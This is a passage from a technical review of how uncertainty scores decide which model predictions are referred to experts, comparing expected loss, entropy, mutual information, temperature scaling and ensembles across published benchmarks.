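(Rank-1 networks are a variational design that needs less computation and randomizes only a few factors in each layer.) A detection AUROC below 50% means the model was usually less uncertain about the Indian photographs, even though it made more errors on them. The further the AUROC fell below 50%, the more performance was lost by ranking the two countries' photographs together. Neither country's curve alone could have shown this.

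The pool's proportions can also change which system ranks first. Without the repetition, Indian photographs make up 6% of the pool, and the dropout ensemble has the best area (96.4%, against 95.9% for the rank-1 ensemble). On the balanced pool, the rank-1 ensemble leads by 2.1 points. A report of the pooled area should therefore also include the two separate areas and the pool's proportions.

### What came after

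The Shifts and RETINA scores are now mainly useful as a record of how the standard methods of 2021 and 2022 performed. Later studies have often reported each shift separately and used areas under other curves. The benchmark that Traub and colleagues used to introduce AUGRC, where lower is better, covers new hospitals, corrupted images and unfamiliar classes. On its tissue slides, the DeepGamblers abstention score had an AUGRC of 0.0035 on familiar data, compared with 0.0081 for the highest class probability. On slides from a different hospital, DeepGamblers had the worse score, 0.124 compared with 0.091, so choosing between the two on familiar slides would have led to the wrong choice for the new hospital.

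*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) uses 23 shifted data sets to test a model that outlines objects in images. Its new training method had a mean AURC of 0.092, compared with 0.102 for the version without adversarial training, and its AURC was better on 19 of the 23. That consistency is more reassuring than a better pooled average, which a few large data sets could dominate. The paper attributes the gain to better calibration, but AURC also improves when a model draws better outlines, so AURC alone can't show which of the two happened.

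When a shift is severe, referral may remove little of the error even if uncertainty ranks wrong pixels fairly well. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) added noise and blur to images. Under the strongest corruption, the overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 0.764 to 0.186, while the AUROC for finding wrong pixels fell only from 0.765 to 0.655. Referral still removed little of the error because most pixels were wrong, so even a perfect ranking would have required referring most of an image. The paper therefore recommends checking this AUROC on a small labelled sample and referring whole images instead of pixels when it drops below about 0.70. However, the AUROC was also 0.648 under mild corruption, where the overlap was still 0.517, so this check can't show how severe a shift is.

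Another criticism is that retention curves ignore the size of the uncertainty. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) argues that a model should become more uncertain as the shift grows, and that a curve based only on the order of the uncertainty values can't test this. It proposes a secondary measure that multiplies each squared error by the model's uncertainty and averages the products. The objection is fair, but the measure is hard to interpret because halving every uncertainty value halves the result, even though the predictions and the order of referral stay the same.

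Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, make the criticism more precise. They consider a user whose penalty is the squared error for each forecast they use and a fixed amount for each one they refer. The best rule for this user is to refer a forecast when its predicted variance exceeds the fixed penalty. Doubling all of a model's variances would leave R-AUC unchanged, but this user would refer different cases and could incur a much larger total penalty. Schneider and colleagues prove that no way of averaging over possible referral penalties makes R-AUC rank all models as this user would. Their result doesn't apply to a clinic that refers a fixed share of its cases, because that clinic uses only the order of the variances.

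## Which uncertainty score should decide what is referred, in theory?

If the expert never errs, the best score for choosing referrals is the model's *expected loss* on each case. The expected loss on an input $x$ is the average loss of the model's prediction over all cases with that input:

$$r(x) = \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]$$

When predictions are simply right or wrong, this is the chance that the prediction is wrong.

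A swapping argument proves the result. Suppose a system retains $k$ cases, so that its expected error is the sum of $r(x)$ over those cases. If it retains case $a$ and refers case $b$, although $r(a) > r(b)$, then swapping the two keeps coverage the same and lowers the expected error by $r(a) - r(b)$. The best set therefore consists of the $k$ cases with the lowest expected loss. This is true for every $k$, and the best set of $k$ cases is always part of the best set of $k+1$, so a single order, from lowest $r(x)$ to highest, minimizes expected error at every coverage, whether the predictor is good or bad.

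The same order minimizes the expected AURC and AUGRC, since each is an average over a curve that this order makes as low as possible at every point. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) prove the AURC case directly in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*. AURC is a weighted sum of the cases' losses, and the weight on each loss falls with the case's position in the order, so the expected sum is smallest when the largest expected losses get the smallest weights.

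Chow's 1970 rule, which rejects a case when its top class probability is too low, is this result for right-or-wrong errors. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* extends it to any loss. Whether a designer sets a target selective risk, a minimum coverage or a fixed cost for each referral, the best system refers the inputs whose expected loss exceeds some threshold, and only the threshold differs. (If many inputs lie exactly at the threshold, the system may have to retain a random share of them to hit its target.)

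### The loss determines the score

If the model's predicted probabilities are correct and it makes the best prediction for the chosen loss, its expected loss has a simple form.

| Loss | Best prediction | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Most likely class | One minus the top class probability |
| Squared error | Mean | Variance of the predicted distribution |
| Log loss | The class probabilities themselves | Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ |
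| Brier loss | The class probabilities themselves | $1-\sum_k p_k^2$ |

Log loss and Brier loss evaluate the whole set of probabilities rather than a single answer. The ensemble's uncertainty score for the Shifts temperature forecasts is the variance in the second row. The variance alone would be incomplete if a forecaster reported a number $m$ other than the mean $\mu$, because the expected squared error would then be the variance plus $(m-\mu)^2$.

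*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) concludes that a decision-maker's loss determines which uncertainty measure to use. Two people with different losses may therefore need different measures for the same predictions.

Entropy is a common uncertainty score for classifiers, but it can rank cases in the wrong order when predictions are scored only as right or wrong. Suppose a model gives one scan class probabilities of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and another (0.5, 0.5, 0). Using natural logarithms, the first has an entropy of 0.950 nats and the second 0.693, so a clinic using entropy would refer the first scan before the second. But the model's chance of error is 40% on the first and 50% on the second. If a data set had equal numbers of both kinds and the clinic referred half the scans by entropy, the error rate on the rest would be 50%. It would be 40% if the clinic referred the scans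 with the lowest top class probability, and 45% if it chose at random.

The first scan has the higher entropy because its remaining 40% is spread over two classes. This spread matters under log loss, but it doesn't affect whether the top answer is right. The Brier score also ranks the scans in the wrong order, with 0.56 for the first and 0.50 for the second. With only two classes, this problem doesn't arise, because all three scores fall as the top probability rises above 50% and therefore produce the same curve.

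Hofman and colleagues tested the theory with a random forest that predicts the type of tree cover from map data. Referral worked best when the uncertainty score was derived from the same loss used for evaluation. This match mattered most when the loss counted only whether each prediction was right or wrong.

Entropy and top probability can also fail to reflect the expected loss when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a disease has five grades, and the model is split evenly between grades 1 and 2 on one scan and between grades 1 and 5 on another. Both scans have an entropy of 0.693 and a top probability of 50%, but if the loss is the squared error in grades, the expected losses are 0.25 and 4. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* criticizes entropy for ignoring the distances between grades, but adds that variance assumes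 equal steps between them, which is often doubtful.

It is also a reason not to use a graded loss to *train* the probabilities. If three neighbouring grades are equally likely, a model trained on absolute error does best by putting all its probability on the middle one. The variance of its predicted grades would then be zero, even though the middle grade is wrong two times in three. It is safer to train with log loss, which is lowest on average when the model predicts the true probabilities, and use the graded loss only to compute the score.

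### Scores that measure only the model's ignorance

Expected loss measures total uncertainty. Its aleatoric part is the loss that would remain if the model predicted the true probabilities. Its epistemic part, called *regret*, is the extra loss from errors in the model's predicted probabilities.

The usual epistemic score for an ensemble of classifiers is *mutual information*, which is the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. It is zero when the members agree exactly and grows as their probabilities move apart. The table gives its value for an ensemble of two models on three scans. The last column is the epistemic part of the expected error when predictions are scored only as right or wrong.

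| Scan | Members' probabilities of disease | Expected error | Mutual information | Epistemic part of expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 99%, 70% | 15.5% | 0.098 | 0 |
| C | 99%, 1% | 50% | 0.637 | 49% |

Mutual information is the wrong score when the doctor never errs. It ranks scan C first for referral, then B, then A, so if the doctor has time for two scans, the model keeps A, where it can only guess. Ranking by expected error would leave the model with B, where it is right about 85% of the time.

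Scan B also shows that ignorance can raise mutual information without affecting the diagnosis. Both members assign disease a probability above one half, so learning which probability is right would not change the diagnosis. The epistemic part of the expected error is therefore zero.

The same preference for total uncertainty appears when models predict numbers. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), total-risk scores gave better referral than excess-risk scores when both came from the log loss.

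### When the expert can be wrong too

The argument for epistemic scores is that a doctor is more likely to help with scan C than with scan A. If scan A is compatible with either diagnosis, a doctor looking at the same image can only guess too, and the referral wastes the doctor's time. On scan C, one of the two models is nearly right, and a doctor with more experience of such scans may well know which.

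Let $r_M(x)$ be the model's expected loss on a case and $r_E(x)$ the expert's. The total expected loss of the two together is

$$\sum_{\text{retained}} r_M + \sum_{\text{referred}} r_E = \sum_{\text{all}} r_M - \sum_{\text{referred}} (r_M - r_E)$$

The first sum on the right is the same whichever cases the system refers. With a limited referral budget, the system should therefore refer the cases with the largest *difference* $r_M - r_E$, as *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves. The system should never refer a case with a negative difference, even if the expert has time to spare.

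*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the same rule for a small model that passes cases to a larger one at a fixed cost. It also shows that the small model's expected error is enough by itself when it ranks cases in the same order as the difference between the two models' expected errors. This happens, for example, if the larger model is equally likely to be right on every case. Relying on the small model's expected error can fail when some labels are pure noise, because the small model then passes on cases that neither model can get right. It can also fail when the larger model is a specialist, because the small model may be least confident on cases outside the specialist's field.

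Now suppose that the expert is the best possible predictor from the same input. The expert's expected loss is then the aleatoric part, and $r_M - r_E$ is the epistemic part. On the three scans, referral to this expert would lower the expected error by 49 percentage points on C and by nothing on A or B. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, reach this rule without mentioning an expert. They penalize the model only for its regret when it predicts and by a fixed amount when it refers, and prove that it should refer a case when its expected regret exceeds that fixed penalty.

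Total and epistemic uncertainty are thus the right scores for two different experts, one who never errs and one who errs only where the input leaves the answer open. Many real experts probably fall somewhere between them. If the expert's expected loss is a share $\alpha$ of the aleatoric part $A(x)$, and $E(x)$ is the epistemic part, then

$$r_M - r_E = (1-\alpha)\,A(x) + E(x)$$

This gives total uncertainty at $\alpha = 0$ and epistemic uncertainty at $\alpha = 1$. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) look for the system with the highest coverage that keeps its selective risk and average regret within set limits. They prove that this system must threshold a weighted sum from the same family.

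An expert can do better than the model's aleatoric limit by using information the model doesn't have. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring more features of each case lowers aleatoric uncertainty on average. A model that sees only scans can't distinguish two patients with identical scans and different diseases, but a doctor who has their blood tests may do so easily. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) makes the more general point that a change of context can turn either kind of uncertainty into the other. The argument against referring scan A therefore holds only if the doctor has just the scan.

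The usual advice can reverse for AI agents that carry out tasks for a user. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes an ambiguous instruction from a missing fact. Ambiguity is a good reason to ask the user, because only the user knows what the instruction meant. Asking about a missing fact may not help, since the user may not know it either.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) says a system should defer when the labels are ambiguous "in a way that favors the expert". A score computed from the model alone can't identify those cases without some assumption about the expert. Estimating $r_E$ directly requires records of experts' answers, and Okati and colleagues show that averaging those answers before computing the error gives a biased estimate. If two readers measure a 10 mm tumour as 8 mm and 12 mm, their average is exact, but a patient who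 sees either reader gets a measurement with a squared error of 4 mm².

### What the retention curve assumes

An error-retention curve in effect sets $r_E$ to zero, so it favours total uncertainty by construction. A score that avoids referring coin-flip cases to the doctor looks worse on this curve, because the curve counts the model's errors on those cases but not the benefit of sparing the doctor. Hofman and colleagues therefore call it "somewhat questionable" to judge aleatoric and epistemic scores by such curves, although researchers commonly do so.

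Franc and Paplhám instead plot average regret on the retained cases against coverage. A coin-flip case adds no regret if even the best predictor would have to guess. Calculating regret requires the true probabilities, but most data sets have only one label per case. Paplhám and colleagues therefore use images that many people have labelled, including 10,000 small photographs with about fifty labels each, and treat the spread of labels as the true probabilities. Their regret includes any shortfall from the best predictor, whether it comes from a shortage of data or from another cause, such as a network that is too simple.

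On those photographs, the choice of curve hardly changed how the methods ranked. Paplhám and colleagues ranked the epistemic scores of 14 methods, once by selective risk and once by regret, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.96. They agreed because the photographs with the highest expected loss mostly also had the highest regret.

The two purposes require different scores when a model is close to the best possible predictor, because most of its remaining error is then noise. On one set of tree images, with networks trained on the full spread of labels, the correlation between the rankings fell to 0.25. Similarly, in Franc and Paplham's simulations, total and epistemic scores reduced regret about equally well with few training examples, but the total score fell behind as the training set grew.

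Knowing the right weighted sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also helps little if the model estimates the two badly. On the two data sets where risk and regret clearly differed, Paplhám and colleagues gave each method the best possible weights for its two estimates. For the typical method, the weighted sum closed only 4% of the gap between its better single estimate and the optimum on one data set, and 9% on the other.

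### When the model's probabilities are wrong

The optimal rule uses the true expected loss, but scores used in practice rely on the model's estimate of it, which may be badly wrong under distribution shift. This is a second reason to use epistemic scores, and it applies even if the expert is perfect.

Suppose both members of an ensemble assign 75% probability to the same diagnosis on a familiar scan, and the diagnosis is right for 75% of such scans. On a scan from a new hospital, they assign 90% and 70% to a diagnosis, but it is right for only 55% of such scans.

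| Scan | Estimated error | True error | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| New hospital | 20% | 45% | 0.032 |

Ranking by total uncertainty would wrongly refer the familiar scan first, while ranking by mutual information would refer the scan from the new hospital. Mutual information does better here only because it happens to rank the scans in the order of their true errors, so the result is consistent with the theorem.

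Only testing can show whether it would do so in a real hospital. Models trained on the same data can all agree on the same wrong answer. Epistemic estimates are also hard to check. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) points out that epistemic uncertainty is not a property of the data, so no "ground truth" exists for a model to learn from.

Expected loss, by contrast, can be learned from labelled cases. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes a second model that predicts the first model's loss on each case. If the second model minimizes its average squared error over all possible functions of the input, its prediction is exactly $r(x)$. The same paper proposes another training objective, which is identical to AUGRC when no scores tie, and proves that minimizing it also gives the right order. The paper also states that AURC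 is at most twice this objective, which is wrong because system A in the earlier three-system example has an AURC of 0.314 and an AUGRC of 0.12. A learned score can fail under shift too, so it would need some labelled cases from the new hospital.

### Calibration and the order of referral

A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Many models are overconfident, and a common fix is to apply a correction to their confidence values after training. If the correction always maps a higher confidence to a higher confidence, the cases stay in the same order. The system then retains the same cases at every coverage, so the accuracy-rejection, risk-coverage and retention curves and the areas under them do not change.

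Some corrections preserve the order only loosely. Histogram binning replaces all confidence values in a range with one number, so the cases in that range are tied and the system has to choose among them arbitrarily. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for this reason. They say isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, leaves the retained set unchanged, but its flat steps also create ties.

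Temperature scaling, the most widely used correction, divides the network's raw class scores by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to add up to one. It preserves the order of cases by top probability when there are two classes, but can change it when there are three or more, because the new top probability then also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. At $T = 2$, one scan's probabilities of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) become about (0.46, 0.27, 0.27), while another's of (0.5, 0.5, 0) stay the same, so the first scan now has the lower top probability. The order switches at a temperature of about 1.6.

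The right order is the one given by the temperature that produces the true probabilities. Changing the temperature usually has little effect. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling made the networks much better calibrated but left E-AURC almost unchanged. Correcting each hospital's scores separately could have a larger effect, because it can change how one hospital's scans rank against the other's in a pooled order, even though the order within each hospital stays the same.

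Calibration matters when the system compares the model's expected loss with something else, such as the cost of a referral or the expert's expected loss. Suppose a model's true error rate is 20% on one scan and 40% on another, and the doctor's is 5% and 30%. Referring the first scan removes 15 percentage points of expected error and referring the second removes 10, so if only one can be referred, it should be the first. An underconfident model might estimate its own error rates at 30% and 70%. These estimates rank the scans correctly, so the model's retention curve would be as good as a calibrated model's. But the gains would appear to be 25 and 40 points, so the system would refer the second scan instead of the first.

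## Which scores have worked best in experiments?

When predictions are simply right or wrong, theory favours the highest class probability (*top probability* below) as a confidence score, provided the model's probabilities are accurate. In experiments, other scores have rarely been better at finding errors, and scores that measure only the disagreement between models have usually done worse. Some disagreement scores are much better than top probability at the separate task of recognizing unfamiliar data. Many comparisons change the predictor along with the score, so a better curve may only reflect better predictions.

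### Finding errors and finding unfamiliar weather

In 2021 Malinin and colleagues compared five scores on one ensemble of ten CatBoost models that classifies cloud and precipitation for Shifts. They used F1-AUC to measure how well each score separates right predictions from wrong ones, and detection AUROC to measure how well it separates the shifted climates from the familiar ones.

| Score | Type of uncertainty | F1-AUC | Shift detection AUROC |
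|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | Total | 58.22% | 66.20% |
| Entropy | Total | 57.89% | 66.76% |
| Mutual information | Epistemic | 56.99% | 83.44% |
| Expected pairwise KL divergence | Epistemic | 56.96% | 83.59% |
| Reverse mutual information | Epistemic | 56.93% | 83.68% |

(The last two scores are further measures of how far apart the members' probabilities are.)

The five scores rank in exactly opposite orders on the two tests, but they differ much less on F1-AUC than on detection. The ensemble was right on 57.3% of records, and at that accuracy a random ranking has an F1-AUC of 48.3% and a perfect one 71.5%. Top probability gets 43% of the way from random to perfect, and mutual information 38%. On detection, they get 32% and 67% of the way. F1-AUC's odd behaviour as accuracy changes doesn't affect this comparison, because all five scores rank the same predictions.

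A score can be very good at detecting shifted records but poor at finding errors, because both the familiar and the shifted records include plenty of right and wrong predictions. The ensemble was right on 68.2% of the familiar records and 46.7% of the shifted ones. A score that separated the two groups perfectly but ordered the records at random within each would have a failure AUROC of only about 0.61. The ensemble's top probability had a failure AUROC of about 0.70, even though it is mediocre at detecting shifted records.

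The temperature forecasts show the same trade-off. Total variance had an F1-AUC of 52.4% and a detection AUROC of 66.0%, while expected pairwise KL divergence had 50.4% and 79.9%. The variance of the members' means, which also measures disagreement, was worse than the KL divergence on both tests.

### Thirteen scores on image classifiers

Jaeger and colleagues built a broader benchmark, FD-Shifts, which tests confidence scores for image classifiers on familiar and shifted data. They found that top probability is often hard to beat, which is why Rabanser and Papernot included it in their experiments. In 2024, Traub and colleagues re-scored the benchmark with AUGRC, which allows a closer look at that finding. The table shows results for four of the 13 scores they tested. Values are AUGRC times 1,000, averaged over several training runs, and lower is better.

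| Test images | Top probability, no dropout at test time | Top probability, dropout average | Entropy, dropout average | Mutual information, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 54.6 | 53.1 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 187 | 176 | 179 | 182 |
| Wildlife | 48.0 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 43.7 |
| Wildlife, shifted | 55.0 | 54.3 | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Tissue slides | 8.13 | 5.64 | 5.64 | 6.13 |
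| Tissue slides, other hospital | 91.3 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 101 |
| House numbers | 3.44 | 3.40 | 3.47 | 3.55 |

Dropout averaging changes both the predictor and the score, so its apparent improvement in most rows may not come from the score alone. The network's final answer comes from averaging many runs and can differ from the answer of a single run. On CIFAR-100 and the wildlife photographs, the networks in the first column were also trained without dropout, because that gave better validation results. The drop from 54.6 to 53.1 on CIFAR-100 could therefore come from better predictions, better ranking or both.

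The tissue slides give a fairer comparison because both columns come from networks trained with dropout. Averaging improved results on slides from the familiar hospitals but made them slightly worse on slides from the other hospital.

The three dropout scores rank the same averaged predictions, so accuracy can't explain the differences between them. Top probability is best or tied for best in every row, and mutual information is worst. On CIFAR-100, the AUGRC gap between these two is 0.0063, which means mutual information's failure AUROC was at least 0.025 lower, by the formula that links the two metrics. On the tissue slides, top probability and entropy tie exactly, as they always do with two classes.

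In these tests, mutual information still performed worse when images were corrupted or came from a different hospital. It measures disagreement, which might be expected to be more useful on unfamiliar images, where a network's own probabilities are less trustworthy.

Traub and colleagues' ranking of the methods also includes a score labelled MCD-EE. This is presumably the expected entropy, the average entropy of the separate dropout runs, which would make it an aleatoric score. On corrupted CIFAR-10 it ranked first of the 13, so its AUGRC was at most 60.4, the value for the top probability of the dropout average. Mutual information had 64.9. On slides from the other hospital, MCD-EE also ranked ahead of the averaged top probability, while mutual information ranked behind it. If the label means what it seems to, a supposedly aleatoric score beat the epistemic one under shift, and the networks'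 noise estimates must have risen on images that were just unfamiliar.

This makes it doubtful that the two kinds of score measure separate things in practice. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* adds to this doubt, since the curves for its aleatoric and epistemic scores were highly correlated. But two scores can share most of their information and still differ in ways that matter, as the weather results show.

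### When every unfamiliar image is an error

FD-Shifts also includes tests with new classes. For example, a network trained to recognize ten kinds of object receives photographs of those kinds mixed with photographs of other objects. It gets all the photographs of other objects wrong because the right answer isn't among its options, so detecting unfamiliar images is a large part of finding its errors.

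Top probability and the highest raw class score make a useful comparison. The raw class score is the network's output for its chosen class before it converts the outputs into probabilities. For CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, both scores come from networks trained in the same way and go with the same predicted class.

| Training data | Test images | Top probability | Highest raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
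| CIFAR-10 | Familiar only | 4.93 | 5.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | With CIFAR-100 classes | 166 | 163 |
| CIFAR-10 | With house numbers | 291 | 288 |
| CIFAR-10 | With Tiny ImageNet classes | 154 | 150 |
| House numbers | Familiar only | 3.44 | 3.97 |
| House numbers | With CIFAR-10 classes | 48.5 | 46.5 |
| House numbers | With CIFAR-100 classes | 48.2 | 46.1 |
| House numbers | With Tiny ImageNet classes | 48.6 | 46.6 |

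The order reverses in all six tests with new classes. The highest raw score ranked last of the 13 methods on familiar CIFAR-10 photographs, but first when new classes from CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet were added. A likely reason is that probabilities compare the classes only with one another. If an unknown object produces weak outputs for every class, the strongest can still get a high probability by being well ahead of the rest, while its raw score stays low.

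Mutual information did not have this advantage. For the CIFAR-10 networks, its AUGRC was 167, 302 and 161 on the three pools with new classes, against 164, 293 and 153 for the entropy of the same dropout average. So the weather result doesn't carry over to these images, at least when the disagreement comes from dropout runs of one network. Disagreement among ten separately trained models may well be more useful than disagreement among ten runs of the same one.

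### How hard is top probability to beat?

Traub and colleagues found that no other score consistently beat top probability across all their tests, which confirms the earlier finding in a weak form. Several scores beat it on some tests, but two of these were the worst on others. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to judge whether the classifier is right, had the best AUGRC on slides from the other hospital (86.1) and the worst on the familiar wildlife photographs (82.0, against 48.0 for top probability). DeepGamblers combined with dropout averaging was best on CIFAR-100, at 52.5, and worst on the other hospital's slides, at 149.

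Even when a specially trained method performs best, the reason may be a better classifier rather than the score, as Feng and co-workers conclude in *Towards Better Selective Classification*.

Cattelan and Silva found scores that worked better for 58 of their 84 ImageNet classifiers, without retraining any of them. The table gives the normalized AURC for one network that improved and one that didn't.

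| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| Highest raw score | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Gap between the two highest raw scores | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Top probability, temperature tuned for log loss | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Top probability, temperature tuned for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Highest normalized raw score | 0.169 | 0.202 |

The last row is the method they recommend. Let $z_k$ be the raw score for class $k$ and $\bar z$ the mean over all classes. The confidence score is

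$$\max_k \frac{z_k-\bar z}{\left(\sum_j |z_j-\bar z|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

where the user chooses $p$ by trying several values on labelled images. Fewer than 500 images were enough to get close to the best result on ImageNet, or less than one image for every two classes.

All the methods that fixed EfficientNet-V2-XL's poor results give less weight to the unlikely classes. To see why that can help, suppose a network gives one photograph a top probability of 60% and spreads the other 40% evenly over 999 classes, so that each gets only 0.04%. It gives a second photograph 65% for one class and 35% for another. Ranking by top probability would put the first photograph ahead of the second for referral. But if the network tends to spread some probability over all the classes whatever the image, the first prediction is more likely to be correct. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the top probabilities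 to 99.96% and 77.5%, so the second photograph is referred first.

Cattelan and Silva suspect that modern training methods cause this behavior. Label smoothing, for instance, trains a network to assign a little probability to every wrong class, and mixup trains it on blends of two images and their labels. Neither method has been proven to be the cause. Their measurements are evidence against the more common explanation, overconfidence, because the networks with very high top probabilities tended to have better rankings.

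The results also qualify what theory and other experiments suggest about temperature scaling. Tuning the temperature for log loss, as is normal, lowered EfficientNet-V2-XL's normalized AURC from 0.440 to 0.351, while tuning it for AURC lowered it to 0.196. Temperature scaling can greatly improve ranking when a network has many classes and a systematic flaw in its confidence scores, but tuning it only for calibration misses most of the benefit.

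Entropy did poorly throughout. Plain entropy did not improve the normalized AURC by more than 0.01 over top probability in any of the 84 networks, which fits the theory for right-or-wrong errors.

The gains also held under some distribution shift. Cattelan and Silva tuned the scores of a ResNet-50 on clean photographs only, then tested it on corrupted ones. At the second of five corruption levels, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 58.9%. Getting back to 80.8% required referring 47.7% of the photographs with top probability and 41.4% with the normalized raw score. On the newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the normalized raw score reduced referrals by less, from 23.8% to 21.3%.

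### Temperature scaling, self-adaptive training and ensembles

Rabanser and Papernot's 2025 experiment compares a cheap correction with two expensive ones. They trained a simple convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50, and tested four versions of each:

- the network with its top probability;
- the same network after temperature scaling;
- a network with self-adaptive training, which trains normally for half the time, then relabels doubtful examples and adds an output for abstaining;
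- an ensemble of five ordinary networks.

Only the first two of the four versions make identical predictions. The table gives E-AURC on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of car models. The car figures are from Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025).

| Network | Images | Top probability | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | CIFAR-100 | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
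| Simple | Cars | 0.176 | 0.177 | 0.166 | 0.159 |
| ResNet-18 | Cars | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| WideResNet-50 | Cars | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.020 |

(The thesis prints 0.26 and 0.23 for self-adaptive training on the two larger networks. Those values would make it about nine times worse than top probability, so they are almost certainly missing a zero, and the table corrects them.)

Rabanser and Papernot report that temperature scaling cut the simple network's expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) on CIFAR-100 from 0.142 to 0.008 but barely changed its E-AURC. The ensemble was less well calibrated than the temperature-scaled network, with an error of 0.019, but had a clearly better E-AURC. For the larger networks, ensembling lowered E-AURC on CIFAR-100 from 0.033 to 0.026 in one case and from 0.031 to 0.026 in the other.

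The FD-Shifts results also suggest that ordinary temperature scaling barely changes the ranking, provided that one score was mislabeled. Traub and colleagues list a temperature-scaled version of the highest raw score, but dividing every raw score by the same constant can't change how the photographs rank. The listed score's results are also almost identical to those of top probability (54.8 against 54.6 on CIFAR-100), so it is presumably temperature-scaled top probability under the wrong name.

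Rabanser and Papernot conclude that only methods that reorder the predictions can meaningfully improve the curve, and that ensembles do this best. The first claim is nearly true by definition if the predictions stay fixed. The claim about ensembles relies on E-AURC, which also changes with accuracy.

Their own tests on language models show how much this matters. They tested two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers science, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. The confidence score was the top probability for the first token of the answer. The last column divides E-AURC by the E-AURC of a random ranking at the same accuracy.

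| Test | Model | Accuracy | E-AURC | Implied normalized AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.37 |

Rabanser and Papernot observe that the larger model has the smaller gap to the oracle, but this is entirely because it is more accurate. The larger model ranked its errors no better than the smaller one relative to what was possible for each, and slightly worse on MMLU.

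Outside language models, the best score in the 2026 mass-spectrum study also got about two thirds of the way from random to the oracle, but the tasks are so different that the match is probably a coincidence.

Rabanser and Papernot also write that temperature scaling left the gap "untouched" for the 4-billion-parameter model. Their MMLU figure is 0.122 after scaling, but 0.107 for plain top probability elsewhere in the same appendix. Unless the two figures come from different sets of questions, scaling made the ranking worse. They report that an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies of the model did shrink the gap.

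### Do ensembles rank better, or only predict better?

Rabanser and Papernot say that ensembles improve ranking. Cattelan and Silva left ensembles out of their experiments, partly because running several networks takes more computation and partly because three 2022 studies they cite suggest that ensembles may be "simply better predictive models". If that is right, a hospital could get the same benefit from a single, more accurate network.

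The E-AURC figures aren't enough to establish which view is right, but they do show how large an accuracy gain the second view needs. Suppose the single ResNet-18 got 75% of the CIFAR-100 photographs right. If the ensemble had the same normalized AURC, it would have to be about 81% accurate to bring E-AURC down from 0.033 to 0.026. Six percentage points would be a large gain from combining five copies of one design, so better ranking probably explains some of the drop in E-AURC.

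Rabanser and Papernot provide some more direct evidence with a second network that predicts errors. On the car photographs, it improved on the confidence scores of every individual network, including the one with self-adaptive training, but not on the ensemble's, though part of that difference may reflect the ensemble's better calibration. The Shifts results are mixed, since ensembling improved the translation curve almost entirely through better predictions and the temperature curve mostly through better ranking.

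Part of the disagreement may come from treating accuracy and ranking as rival explanations. Averaging gives better probabilities, which help with both. When two members confidently contradict each other, their average is near 50%, so the case is among the first referred. The average therefore already reflects the members' disagreement. This would explain why the averaged top probability beat mutual information in both the weather ensemble and the dropout networks, even though only mutual information measures disagreement separately.

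None of the comparisons above directly tests whether an ensemble's probabilities rank its predictions better than a single member's do. Such a test would take little compute. It would rank the ensemble's predictions twice, once by the ensemble's probability for its answer and once by a single member's probability for the same answer. Overall accuracy would be identical, so any difference between the two curves would come from the ranking.

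Cattelan and Silva's work offers a useful standard for a single network. After they tuned each network's score, the 84 networks ranked almost the same by AURC as by accuracy. If an ensemble had a lower AURC than a single network of equal accuracy, with both scores tuned, it would be better at ranking its predictions by uncertainty.

### Choosing a score

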